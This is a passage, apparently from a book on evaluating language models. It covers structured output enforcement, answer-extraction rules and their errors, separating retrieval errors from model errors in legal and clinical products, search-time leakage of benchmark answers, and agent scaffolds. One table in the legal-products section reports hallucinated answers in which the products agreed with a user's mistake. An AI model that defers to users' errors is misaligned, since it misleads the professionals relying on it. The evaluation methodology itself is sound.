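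*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) gives a starker example from a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid whether or not the software enforced the schema, but 91.5% were correct without enforcement and 48.0% with it. Almost all the new errors were wrong durations. For example, the model entered 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting, and a calendar would have accepted it.

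That result is odd, because if the unenforced entries were all valid, blocking invalid tokens should have changed almost nothing. The enforcing software was probably stricter than the validity check, perhaps about spacing or the order of fields, or something else differed between the two conditions. An evaluator who sees such a gap should find the first token where the two replies differ.

Verma's results on function calls matched the theory's prediction. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B already produced valid calls every time, and enforcement left their accuracy unchanged at about 55%. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100% and of correct calls from 52.0% to 57.5%. The models differed more when no function suited the request. Qwen3-8B made no call in 91.5% of these cases and Mistral in only 46%, a difference that would not appear in a test that forces a call.

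Ray recommends reporting the share of replies that are valid but wrong, since no parser or retry rule will catch them. If a label reader returns valid records for 98 of 100 photographs and 80 of those records are correct, that share is 18%.

### A four-arm test

To find out how a structured output mode affects a particular app, an evaluator can run the same test items under four conditions, or arms, on the same endpoint.

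| Arm | What happens | Product it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, then conversion | The model answers in prose, and a second call turns the answer into JSON | An app with a separate extractor |
| JSON requested | The prompt describes the schema, and nothing enforces it | A prototype, or an app on an endpoint without enforcement |
| JSON requested and enforced | The prompt is identical, and the software enforces the schema | An app that uses the provider's schema mode |
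| Reasoning first, JSON after | The model works in free text, then writes enforced JSON in the same reply | An app that shows or logs the working, or one built on a reasoning model |

The gap between free text and requested JSON measures how much worse a model performs when it has to do the task and format the answer at the same time. Mistakes in converting the free text to JSON also affect the gap, so the conversion needs its own check. A long schema adds instructions as well as a format, so the free-text prompt should ask for the same information in prose, as Fan's control did.

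To measure the effect of enforcing JSON, an evaluator can compare the model's scores when the prompt only requests JSON with its scores when a structured output mode also enforces it. The prompts must match word for word. The evaluator should score every reply twice, once as the app's parser would and once by looking for the correct answer anywhere in the reply.

Comparing the enforced arm with the reasoning-first arm shows whether the model does better when it reasons in prose before answering. If the enforced schema already has a reasoning field before the answer, the comparison shows whether reasoning inside JSON is worse than reasoning in prose. If it has no such field, the comparison measures the value of reasoning before the answer at all. Both tests are reasonable, but evaluators have to state in the report which one they ran.

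A model should score about the same whether it reasons in prose and then switches to JSON in the same reply, or a second call converts its prose to JSON. If the scores differ, the switch or the conversion is probably at fault. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) describe a way to switch in which the model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, and the software then starts to enforce the schema. An opening brace is a risky trigger, because a model that writes the set {1, 2, 3} in its working would start the JSON too early. Using the token that would normally end the reply as the trigger avoids this. In their later study, the method added fewer than 15 tokens to a reply, whereas a second call nearly doubled the total number of tokens.

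For open models, the evidence favours getting the answer in free text first and converting it to the required structure in a second call. Lee and colleagues found that, compared with asking for a single structured reply, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two. Turning on the model's thinking mode improved accuracy in 43 and reduced it in 11.

All four arms need the same reasoning setting and a token limit that almost no reply reaches. Testing a few wordings of the schema also helps, since a single wording may happen to suit one model. Tam and colleagues used nine combinations of prompt and format. If the app forces a function call, the enforced arm should too, and the items should include some where the right response is to make no call. Whether a question is multiple-choice or open-ended also affects scores, especially on safety tests, so the question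 format has to stay the same across the arms.

A reasoning model may already be able to reason first in the enforced arm, because the schema applies only to the visible answer. Lee and colleagues set up their thinking tests this way, and none of the six open models lost more than about three points on average on any of the three reasoning benchmarks. But asking Qwen3-32B for an essay in LaTeX, a typesetting format, lowered its quality score by 6.8 points without thinking and 8.4 with it. A model can work out a number before filling in a field, but it still has to write the essay itself in the required format.

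## Checking answer extraction and post-processing

Whether a model replies in prose or JSON, software has to find the answer before anyone can score or use it. An evaluator's extractor is part of the measurement, so if it misses a correct answer, the published score is wrong. Users lose nothing, though, and the evaluator can fix the extractor and rescore the saved replies. In a product, users receive the extractor's output. If the label-reading app's extractor puts a batch number in the expiry field, the customer sees it there, so a test of the app has to count that error even when the model transcribed the label perfectly.

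Evaluation code and product code are easy to confuse because the same script can serve as either. A script that takes the last number in a reply is a measuring tool in a mathematics benchmark and a product component in a calculator app. It is part of the product if the user's result depends on it. Evaluators who fix a product's extraction errors by hand will overestimate the product. Errors left in the evaluators' own extractor will usually make them underestimate the model.

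### Pattern rules

The simplest extractor is a pattern rule, which searches a reply for fixed wording, such as "The answer is", and takes whatever follows. Pattern rules are fast, use little compute and give the same result every time, but each one depends on models phrasing their answers in a certain way.

Verma measured how much the choice of rule matters by saving one set of Qwen3-8B's answers to the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K arithmetic test and scoring it three times.

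| Rule | Replies scored as correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last number anywhere in the reply | 1,192 | 90.4% |
| Number after a "####" marker | 1,159 | 87.9% |
| Number after a phrase such as "answer is" or a closing equals sign, otherwise the last number | 720 | 54.6% |

The marker rule missed some replies that gave the final value elsewhere. The phrase rule often returned an intermediate result. For example, a rule like this can return 60 if a solution includes "5 × 12 = 60" before reaching a total of 460.

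The experiment doesn't show which score is most accurate, because Verma didn't compare the rules with hand-marked answers. Elsewhere in the book, the same model scores 92.0% on the same problems, with the same token limit, under a rule described only as "strict". Either the rule or the prompt was probably different, so someone else would need the code, not just that description, to reproduce a score.

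The gap between the scores that different rules produce can be much larger for some models than for others. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks using ten models. One of them, RedSage-Bench, reports several scores for the same replies, with none designated as official. Exact match accepts only the correct letter by itself, while prefix match accepts any reply that begins with that letter.

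| Model | Exact match | Prefix match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.5% | 91.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.3% | 85.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.1% | 45.6% |
| Primus-Merged 8B | 0.3% | 80.0% |

Primus-Merged, a small model specialised in cybersecurity, often gives the right letter and then keeps writing. Someone who saw only its exact-match score would conclude that it knew almost nothing about the subject. Such cases are unusual. Eight of the ten models scored differently under different rules, but the median gap was only 1.3 points.

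Evaluators can look for this problem without an answer key by checking how often two extraction rules give different results. In another of the audited tests, models rated software flaws by writing a CVSS vector, a standard code for severity. One rule checked only the last line of the reply, and another took the last vector anywhere in it. Among replies where at least one rule found a vector, the two rules gave different results for 96.5% of those from Primus-Merged and none of those from GPT-5.4.

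An extraction rule can't recover an answer the model never gave. One benchmark's prompt asked for replies in the form "ANSWER: X", and Gemma 4 often copied the X instead of choosing a letter. Another benchmark allowed only five output tokens, below the minimum GPT-5.4's endpoint accepts, so all 2,189 requests failed. The extractor searched the error messages for the letters A to D and gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. When Berriche and colleagues raised the limit to 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. Rescoring saved replies isolates the exact effect of an extraction rule, but fixing a prompt or a token limit requires collecting new replies.

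Testers also need to state how they score replies that the extractor cannot read. On one task, the extractor could read only two of Gemma 4's 1,000 replies, and both were correct. The benchmark's own method left out the unreadable replies, which gave a score of 100%, while counting them as wrong would give 0.2%. After Berriche and colleagues standardised the prompt, settings and scoring, Gemma 4 scored 70.9%.

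### Models as extractors

A general language model can also do the extraction. The evaluator gives it the question and the reply, and asks for the final answer. The evaluator can also include the correct answer and ask whether the reply matches it, which makes the model a judge as well as an extractor. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a paper on the EuroLLM family of models for European languages, scored most of its benchmarks this way because some models don't follow the format that pattern rules need. It averaged the verdicts of three large models. One judge was a Qwen3 model, and the comparison included other Qwen3 models. Averaging reduces the effect of any bias that judge has towards its own family, but doesn't remove it.

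Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe an early fine-tuned extractor in *xFinder*. They collected replies from ten models and labelled the final answer in each, using GPT-4 for a first pass on the training data and people for the mathematics questions and any disagreements. They then fine-tuned 19 small models on 26,900 examples and tested them on replies to 11 new tasks. The smallest, with 500 million parameters, extracted the right answer 93.4% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the best set of pattern rules and 69.6% for GPT-4. GPT-4 may have done badly partly because it hadn't learned the study's labelling conventions, and current general models would probably do better.

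Pattern rules can still work well when they suit the replies. Yu and colleagues scored Llama 3 8B on GSM8K with the rules from three popular evaluation packages and got 80.3%, 77.0% and 2.2%. Their own extractor gave 80.2%, almost the same as the best of the three.

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 210-million-parameter scorer that reads the question, the reply and the correct answer. They compared it with pattern rules on 36 models and 15 tasks, using a larger model's verdicts (Nemotron's) as the reference. On multiple-choice questions, the pattern rules agreed with Nemotron 88.8% of the time and the fine-tuned scorer 97.7%. People who checked 3,212 of Nemotron's verdicts agreed with 97.5% of them, so the reference contains some errors.

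The pattern rules also changed the rankings. On multiple-choice tasks, they lowered Qwen3 32B's accuracy by 23.8 points, which dropped it about 18 places among the 36 models. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy barely changed, but it rose six places as others fell. Only half a point of Qwen's loss came from replies that the rules couldn't parse. The rest came from the step that compares the extracted text with the correct answer, which can fail if, for example, a model writes out the chosen option instead of its letter. So a low rate of parsing failures is weak evidence that the scores are right.

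Fine-tuned scorers can also treat models unequally. On mathematics, the scorer agreed with Nemotron on 97.2% of Apertus 70B's replies but only 83.5% of Ministral 3 14B's, although its training data included both models. Using it to compare the two could therefore be unfair.

### How extraction errors can reverse a ranking

The effect of extraction errors on a score depends on how many right answers the extractor misses and how many wrong ones it credits:

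measured accuracy = A(1 − m) + (1 − A)f

Here A is the model's true accuracy, m is the share of its right answers that the extractor misses, and f is the share of its wrong answers that the extractor marks as correct. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, so A = 80%. If m = 10%, the extractor misses 80 right answers and marks the other 720 as correct. If f = 2%, it also marks four of the 200 wrong answers as correct, so the measured accuracy is 72.4%.

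Suppose a second model has a true accuracy of 76% but words its answers more conventionally, so m is only 1%. With the same f, its measured accuracy is 0.76 × 0.99 + 0.24 × 0.02, or 75.7%. The first model therefore appears to be 3.3 points worse than the second, although it is actually four points better.

This reversal can't happen if m and f are the same for both models and add up to less than 100%. The formula can also be written as f + A(1 − m − f), so the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − m − f. With m = 10% and f = 2%, a four-point gap shrinks to 3.5 points. An extractor that is often wrong can therefore still rank models correctly under these conditions.

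Both m and f count wrong verdicts, which are less common than wrong extractions. For example, if the correct option is A, the model chooses B and the extractor reads C, the reply is still correctly marked wrong. In the xFinder study, the best pattern rules extracted the model's answer correctly from 74.4% of replies but gave the right verdict on 88.7%.

An evaluator who knows m and f can recover the true accuracy:

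A = (measured accuracy − f) / (1 − m − f)

For the first model, this gives (0.724 − 0.02) / 0.88, or 80%. Statisticians call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the same relationship. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the error rates from a hand-labelled sample and reporting the corrected score with a confidence interval.

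One way the correction can fail is if it uses another model's error rates. With the second model's m of 1%, the first model's corrected accuracy would be only 72.6%, and the ranking would still be wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that sharing one correction between models assumes that the scorer behaves the same way on all of them.

The correction can also fail when there are too few hand labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a model to check whether recommended items were in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, one of the error rates was estimated from three hand-labelled items, so the only possible estimates were 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. Three of the four corrected results were below zero.

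### When better extraction hardly changes the ranking

Extraction failures do not always change model rankings much. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) reports results for 15 open models on BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks, in English and Korean. The models were asked to put each final answer in a box. In Korean, the first extractor failed on 98.0% of Gemma 3 4B's replies and 66.8% of Olmo 3 7B's. BenchHub's developers then improved the Korean rules and rescored every reply. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.99, about what one model rising two places would produce.

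The most likely reason is that the worst failures affected a few small models, which can gain many points and still rank near the bottom. The ranking was therefore reliable even though some of the scores were not. Someone considering Gemma 3 4B for a Korean app would still have needed the corrected score.

The details are less certain than the correlation suggests. The appendix reports in one place that extraction still failed on 1.1% of Gemma's replies after the update, and in another that 43.4% had no readable answer. The developers read 160 of the remaining failures and found a valid answer in only two, which suggests that the new rules missed few answers. But they didn't report a similar check of the extracted answers, so f is unknown.

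### What a product does after the model replies

In a product test, the evaluator has to decide how closely an answer must match the correct one, and the right choice depends on what the product does with the answer. In *Beyond Exact Match*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the brand, colour, size and material of 200 products. They used four prompts, collected 6,400 answers, and scored each answer by exact match and by fuzzy match, which accepts similar text. Their measure was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of extracted values that are right with the share of labelled values that the model found.

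GPT-4o-mini's F1 was 0.496 with exact matching and 0.617 with fuzzy matching, a difference of 0.121. Under fuzzy matching, the two models tested differed by only 0.005. Changing the scoring rule therefore affected F1 about 23 times as much as changing the model, although the abstract mistakenly says five times. The ratio is so large partly because the study compared only two inexpensive models of similar ability.

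Dwivedi and Soni recommend fuzzy matching, which accepts reasonable answers such as "100% cotton" for "Cotton". That answer should count as right in a test of whether the model understood the description. But if a shop's filter recognises only "Cotton", shoppers who use the filter won't find the item, and the product has failed. Fuzzy matching can also be dangerous. The study's version looks for the shorter text inside the longer one, so it would give "0.5 mg" full marks when the label is "5 mg", a tenfold error in the dose.

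Besides extracting the answer, a product can validate it, ask the model again, take a vote among several replies or correct the text. Each of these steps can raise the product's accuracy without changing the model.

Validation with a retry works best when the model's errors vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model reads 90% of medicine labels correctly, and the app's validation rules reject 80% of the wrong readings and, by mistake, 2% of the right ones. The rules reject 9.8% of all readings, and the app asks the model to read those labels again. If each attempt is independent and the app accepts the second reading, accuracy rises to 88.2% + 9.8% × 0.9, or 97.0%, with about 10% more calls. But if the model misread the labels because the photographs were blurred, it may make the same mistakes again, and accuracy stays at 90% if every error repeats.

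Voting has the same limitation. If a model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt, the chance that at least two of three are right is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 89.6%. If it has only a 40% chance and its wrong answers agree, voting lowers accuracy to 35.2%. If a model scores 80% because it always gets the same 80% of questions right, voting changes nothing. Wang and colleagues' comparison of APIs and chatbots found that two API runs were both right or both wrong on 96.9% of questions, so voting would have helped little. A product also has to standardise answers before it counts the votes, or "500 mg" and "0.5 g" will count as different answers.

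Correction replaces the model's text with something more plausible. An app might fix a spelling error by changing "paracetmol" to the nearest name on a list of medicines, "paracetamol". But if the list includes prednisone but not prednisolone, the same step could change a correct reading of "prednisolone" to "prednisone", which is a different drug.

To separate these effects from the model's accuracy, a developer can log every attempt, then score the model's first reply by hand and the final fields as the app delivers them. The first score measures how well the model read the label, and the second measures how accurate the customer's results were. In the retry example, these scores would be 90% and 97%. The report should give both, along with the number of calls per label, because a rival model tested with a single call would be at a disadvantage.

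### A procedure for checking extraction

Evaluators should save each complete reply before any software trims or converts it, so that they can change the extractor later without paying for new replies. They should then score the saved replies with several extractors, such as a strict pattern rule, a lenient one and a model. They should choose the main extractor on a separate set of replies before seeing any rankings, or they may be tempted to pick the one that favours the expected winner. The report should give each model's score under every extractor and the share of its replies on which the extractors disagree.

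The best place to look for faults is in replies where the extractors disagree, but several extractors can make the same mistake. A person should therefore also mark a random sample of each model's replies without seeing the extractor's verdict or the model's name. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed the automatic verdict, which could have biased people towards agreeing with it.

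A sample of 200 replies per model is enough to find a serious problem. If the model is right 80% of the time, the sample will contain about 160 right answers and 40 wrong ones. An estimated m of 10% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±5 points. The estimate of f is less precise because it uses only the 40 wrong answers. Even if the extractor credits none of them, the true f could be as high as 7%, which would add about 1.4 points to the model's score. If two models' scores are closer than that, the evaluator needs to check more wrong answers before ranking the models.

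A product's extractor needs testing on outputs from more than one model, especially if the developer fine-tuned it on outputs from the current one. Suppose the app's present model transcribes 94% of labels correctly, and 92% are still correct after extraction. A new model transcribes 96% correctly, but only 87% are still correct after the same extractor processes them. Switching to the new model would make the app worse, even though the model transcribes labels more accurately. Retraining the extractor on the new model's transcripts might fix this, and training it on varied outputs from the start may also help. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues left some models out of their scorer's training data, its accuracy on those models fell by no more than about three points, but the data still included replies from many other models. Accuracy may fall further for an extractor trained on only one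 model's transcripts.

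## Separating retrieval errors from model errors

When a product looks up documents before it answers, the documents can cause mistakes. Suppose a clinic's chatbot wrongly tells a 65-year-old that a vaccine isn't free. A better model would fix the mistake if the current model misread this year's funding rule, but not if the product retrieved last year's rule and the model read it correctly.

### How a retrieval layer works

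Most retrieval layers work in five steps. The model, or a separate program, turns the user's question into search queries. A search engine compares the queries with an index of documents by matching either words or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. A ranking step sorts the results. The software then selects passages that fit in the model's input, and the model answers from them, usually with citations.

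*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three legal research products. The table's examples for query writing, search and answering come from that study, and the other two examples are invented.

| Step | Example of a failure | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Query writing | A question about a plane crash turns on negligence, but the product retrieves sources on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases | The logged query leaves out the main issue |
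| Search | A question about the "moral wrong doctrine" brings up moral turpitude, an unrelated term | The query is sensible, but the right document isn't in the results |
| Ranking | An overruled case comes above the case that overruled it | The right document is in the results but not in the model's input |
| Passage selection | The software sends a rule without the exception on the next page | The citation names the right document, but the logged passage lacks the answer |
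| Answering | The model presents a defendant's statement as the court's ruling | The logged passage contradicts the reply |

Without the logs, an outsider usually sees only the citations and can't tell whether a missing document was ranked too low or never found. A correct citation doesn't prove that retrieval worked, because a model can sometimes name the right source without searching. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), the model o3, without search, included the right source among its ten suggestions per claim for 27% of 659 clinical claims, compared with 54% for CaBot, a system with a literature database. When a question has many relevant sources, an evaluator can compare a product's citations with an expert's list. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) does this using 20 published medical reviews.

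### Three test conditions

An evaluator can separate retrieval errors from model errors by asking the same questions under three conditions: with no documents, with the correct document supplied by the evaluator, and with the product's own retrieval. The no-documents score measures what the model knows from training, and the supplied-document score measures how well it uses the right text. In the third condition, the evaluator also records whether the right passage reached the model.

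For example, a product finds the right passage for 70% of questions. Its model is right 95% of the time with the passage and 50% without it. The product's accuracy is

0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 50% = 81.5%

Accuracy is 81.5%, and perfect retrieval would raise it to 95%. Retrieval errors therefore account for 13.5 points of the shortfall, and the model's errors in using correct passages account for the other 5.

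Counting errors in the logs would give a different split. Out of 1,000 questions, the product gets 185 wrong, 150 after retrieval failed and 35 after it worked. But retrieval failed on 300 questions, and the model gets 5% wrong even with the right passage, so it would have got 15 of those 150 wrong anyway. Retrieval is therefore responsible for only 135 errors.

A developer can use the same figures to decide what to fix. Suppose a new model always answered correctly when given the right passage, but did no better than the old one without it. It would add only 3.5 points, because retrieval would still supply the right passage 70% of the time.

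The calculation assumes that a wrong passage lowers accuracy no more than having no passage. If wrong passages mislead the model and cut its accuracy to 30%, the product scores 75.5%, and the loss from retrieval grows to 19.5 points. The calculation also assumes that retrieval fails on questions of average difficulty, but it may fail more often on obscure rules, which the model is also less likely to get right without a passage. Evaluators can check both assumptions by comparing the three conditions on only the questions where retrieval failed.

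### AusClinBench

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models in the no-documents and supplied-document conditions between July and October 2026. Epstein, a general practitioner, wrote 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the government subsidises. Each model answered from the question alone, then again with the exact clause Epstein had used to write the answer key.

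Without the clause, accuracy ranged from 51.5% for Llama 4 Maverick to 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra Pro. With it, every model scored at least 90%, and the best made no errors. The scores with the clause exclude 15 unsuitable questions and any that a model had declined to answer without the clause. On matching pairs of answers, pooled accuracy rose from 77.5% without the clause to 96.9% with it.

| Without the clause | With the clause | Pairs of answers | Share |
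|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,607 | 76.7% |
| Wrong | Right | 684 | 20.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 81 | 2.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 26 | 0.8% |

Supplying the clause fixed 684 of 765 wrong answers. On one question about a recently changed vaccine recommendation, all 28 models were wrong without the clause, and 25 of them gave the earlier rule. All 28 were right with it. Another 26 answers got worse with the clause, but this may reflect run-to-run variation rather than an effect of the clause, because two identical runs of one model differed on 2.8% of answers.

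The supplied-clause score is an upper bound on what better retrieval could achieve on these questions, and Epstein says it isn't a product result. A product has to find the clause first, and it may send the model an old version, a neighbouring clause or several clauses at once. The test included none of these cases. On 37 questions, the clause also contains part of the answer word for word. One is about the maximum fine for using patients' testimonials in advertising, which the clause gives as $60,000. Without the clause, 12 of the 28 models answered correctly, and with it all 28 did.

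The document an evaluator treats as correct can also be wrong. For a question on rheumatic fever, Epstein used a 2017 review that a 2020 guideline had replaced. Nineteen models gave the current answer without any document and were marked wrong. Epstein later corrected the answer key and withdrew the supplied-clause results for that question.

The no-documents condition is also in some doubt because three Claude models ran through Claude Code, and Epstein didn't record whether they had access to tools there. If they could search, their scores aren't purely from memory. Leaving these models out hardly changes the overall result.

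In July, Epstein also gave ten models live web search instead of the clause. All ten improved, to between 84% and 95%, even though for some questions the easiest answer to find online was an outdated or foreign rule. Those runs used an earlier version of the scoring, so subtracting their scores from the supplied-clause scores wouldn't reliably measure the loss from retrieval. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) tests retrieval and use together by requiring the model to find, cite and apply the right policy from a fixed set of documents.

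### Legal research products

In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues put 202 legal questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI through their websites. LexisNexis was advertising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations." The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of questions and hallucinated on 17%, while Westlaw was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Practical Law hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI but gave incomplete answers, including refusals, to 62% of questions.

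The products showed which documents they had retrieved, so the researchers could look for likely causes. The table shows the share of each product's hallucinated answers attributed to each cause, and some answers had more than one.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Used a source that didn't apply, such as an overruled case | 38% | 23% | 34% |
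| Made an error of reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreed with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Westlaw hallucinated about twice as often as Lexis+ AI, so these percentages overstate the difference in their retrieval. Missed sources contributed to hallucinations in about 8% of all Lexis+ AI answers and 7% of all Westlaw answers, while reasoning errors contributed to hallucinations in about 5% and 20%. Westlaw's extra errors therefore seem to come mostly from how its model used the documents. Its answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. These causes are inferred, because the researchers couldn't see the exact passages the models received and didn't run a test in which they supplied the documents.

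GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three products, but the difference doesn't show how much retrieval helped. GPT-4 ran through the API without search and was told not to hedge, which may have led it to guess. The products had their own prompts and interfaces, and possibly different models. Westlaw's product appeared to use GPT-4, so running GPT-4 with the relevant cases in its prompt would have been a useful comparison.

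LexisNexis released a new version after the tests and said its promise was "not perfection" but hallucination-free linked citations. This promise is narrow because a linked case can be real and still not support the answer. When the researchers asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case with a plaintiff surnamed Luther. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, refused the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research three times, then granted it after the first results came out.

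### Clinical products

Two more recent studies compared OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering product for doctors, with general models, and reached opposite conclusions. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that the general models performed better. The version published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 tested newer models. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that it used 500 questions from the public benchmarks MedQA and HealthBench and 100 based on real physicians' queries. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed both OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI.

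Later that month, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to 620 questions from OpenEvidence's own users, without knowing which system wrote each answer. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins was 24.7 percentage points higher than its share of losses. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's share of wins was 21.1 points lower than its share of losses. All the systems ran through APIs, and the general models had web search.

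Neither study can show whether retrieval caused the difference in results, because OpenEvidence may differ from a general model in its weights, prompts, document collection and answer style. Style matters because the physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons. To isolate retrieval, an evaluator could give Claude the documents that OpenEvidence cites, then compare the resulting answers with those Claude writes after its own search. If most of OpenEvidence's lead disappeared when Claude used those documents, they would be the likely reason for the lead.

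The two studies also differ in their questions, graders and scoring. The real queries in the *Nature Medicine* study came from an institution's ChatGPT system, and doctors may ask ChatGPT different things. But the source of the questions can't be the whole explanation, because OpenEvidence also led by 14.1 points on HealthBench questions in the second study.

The independence of both studies has been questioned. OpenEvidence collected the data and paid the physicians for the study in which it performed best, but the researchers had no affiliation with the company and analysed the results without knowing which system was which. Only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed the survey. OpenEvidence accused the *Nature Medicine* team of hiding a conflict of interest, saying they had asked for its API to build a competing product. Eric Oermann, a member of that team, replied that they had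 disclosed their relevant interests. UpToDate objected that nobody could reproduce the study's sample of questions. A reviewer in the journal's *Peer Review File* saw "fundamental flaws" in an early draft but thought the finding about benchmark scores might be right.

### When search finds the answer key

In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski describes another of OpenEvidence's objections, that general models have already been exposed to common benchmark questions. This can happen in training, but a product with search can also look up the answers during the test.

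Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for this on medical benchmarks. They separated three kinds of leakage: search results that point to a benchmark's files or an exam site, pages that contain the question but not the answer, and pages that contain both. To find them in the logs, they:

1. Matched web addresses against a list of dataset hosts and exam sites.
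2. Found the longest run of text that a page shared with the question, and divided its length by the question's.
3. Asked a language model whether the page gave away the answer.

On one benchmark, people confirmed every answer leak that the model flagged, but the model missed about one in six leaks. A suspicious web address alone is weak evidence of a leak. On MedQA, the open-source research agent Tongyi DeepResearch scored 88.0% on questions where such addresses came up and 92.8% on the rest.

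Tongyi DeepResearch found leaked answers to about 24% of the questions on MedMCQA, another medical exam benchmark. It scored 72.5% with search off and 87.3% with search on. Without the questions whose answers leaked, its score with search on falls to about 85%, so most of the gain probably came from ordinary research. That estimate is rough because the remaining questions may be easier or harder than the excluded ones, and the method misses some leaks.

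Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but scored 99% with search and 97% without. Leaked answers help only on questions the model would otherwise get wrong. If a model scored 40% on a harder test without search, and search then turned up leaked answers to a random 60% of the questions and the model got 95% of those right, its score would rise to 73%.

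Limiting search to trusted sources doesn't always prevent leakage. The agent Valyu, which seems to search curated sources, opened no leaked answers for the same 100 MedQA questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from articles in the medical database PubMed. Whether that is a fault depends on what the test is meant to show. A doctor who asks about a trial wants the product to find the article, but a test doesn't measure medical reasoning if the product just copies the article's conclusion.

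### When search can't be turned off

If a product's search can't be turned off, as with Gemini in the chatbot audit, an evaluator can't directly measure how the product scores without retrieved documents. The prompt can ask the model not to search, but an answer without citations may still have used search.

The closest model on the API can provide a substitute score, but that score also reflects all the other differences between the API and the product. If the product accepts uploads, invented documents are a better option. An evaluator could write a policy for a fictional clinic that offers free flu vaccines from age 62, then ask about it in one chat with the policy attached and in another without it. The clinic isn't online or in the model's training data, so a reply of 62 with the policy attached shows that the product used the document. A reply of 65 in that chat suggests that the product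 fell back on a more familiar rule or never passed the right passage to the model. This tests the product's handling of uploaded files, which may rely on different software from its web search.

To test web search itself, an evaluator can write new questions about real, public rules and keep them and their answers private. AusClinBench keeps 112 of its 142 questions unpublished. The product can still find the official rules, as it would for a real user, but not the answer key.

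## Comparing models across agent scaffolds

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps. Its scaffold may let it search, edit files, run programs and check its own work. If two companies test their models in different scaffolds, the gap between their scores could come from the models, the scaffolds or both.

### How the loop works

Suppose the label-reading app has a bug that turns "EXP 03/27" into 27 March, and an agent has to fix it. ReAct, one of the simplest scaffolds, works in a loop:

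1. The software sends the model the task and a list of tools, such as a command line.
2. The model asks for an action, perhaps running the app's tests.
3. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The model reads the longer conversation and asks for another action, until it submits an answer or runs out of tokens.

A planner-then-executor scaffold has two phases. First the model writes a plan without using tools, such as "reproduce the bug, find the date code, change it, run the tests." Then the same model receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out with tools. The plan can keep the agent on task, but it can also mislead the agent, because the model wrote it before seeing any code.

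Other designs add a reviewer. In a planner-actor-rater scaffold, the rater checks progress and can ask for revisions. Triframe, a scaffold from the evaluation organisation METR, reviews every action before running it. One call to the model suggests a strategy, several more propose actions, others rate the proposals, and the software runs only the highest-rated action.

Coding products build on the ReAct loop. OpenAI's Codex is close to it, while Claude Code can also start subagents, which are separate model runs that handle part of the work.

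| Scaffold | Prompts | Tools | Memory | Retries and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | The task and brief instructions | Whatever the evaluator supplies | The conversation so far | The model sees an error and may try again |
| Planner-then-executor | One for planning, one for doing | None during planning | The plan, then a new conversation | As in ReAct, with a plan to return to |
| Codex | Long instructions, including to-do lists | A more sophisticated file editor | Earlier reasoning, plus a summary once the conversation gets too long | METR added retries for timed-out requests in its tests |
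| Claude Code | Long instructions, including to-do lists | Subagents that search code or plan | The conversation and a to-do list | METR added the same retries |

### When a coding product adds little

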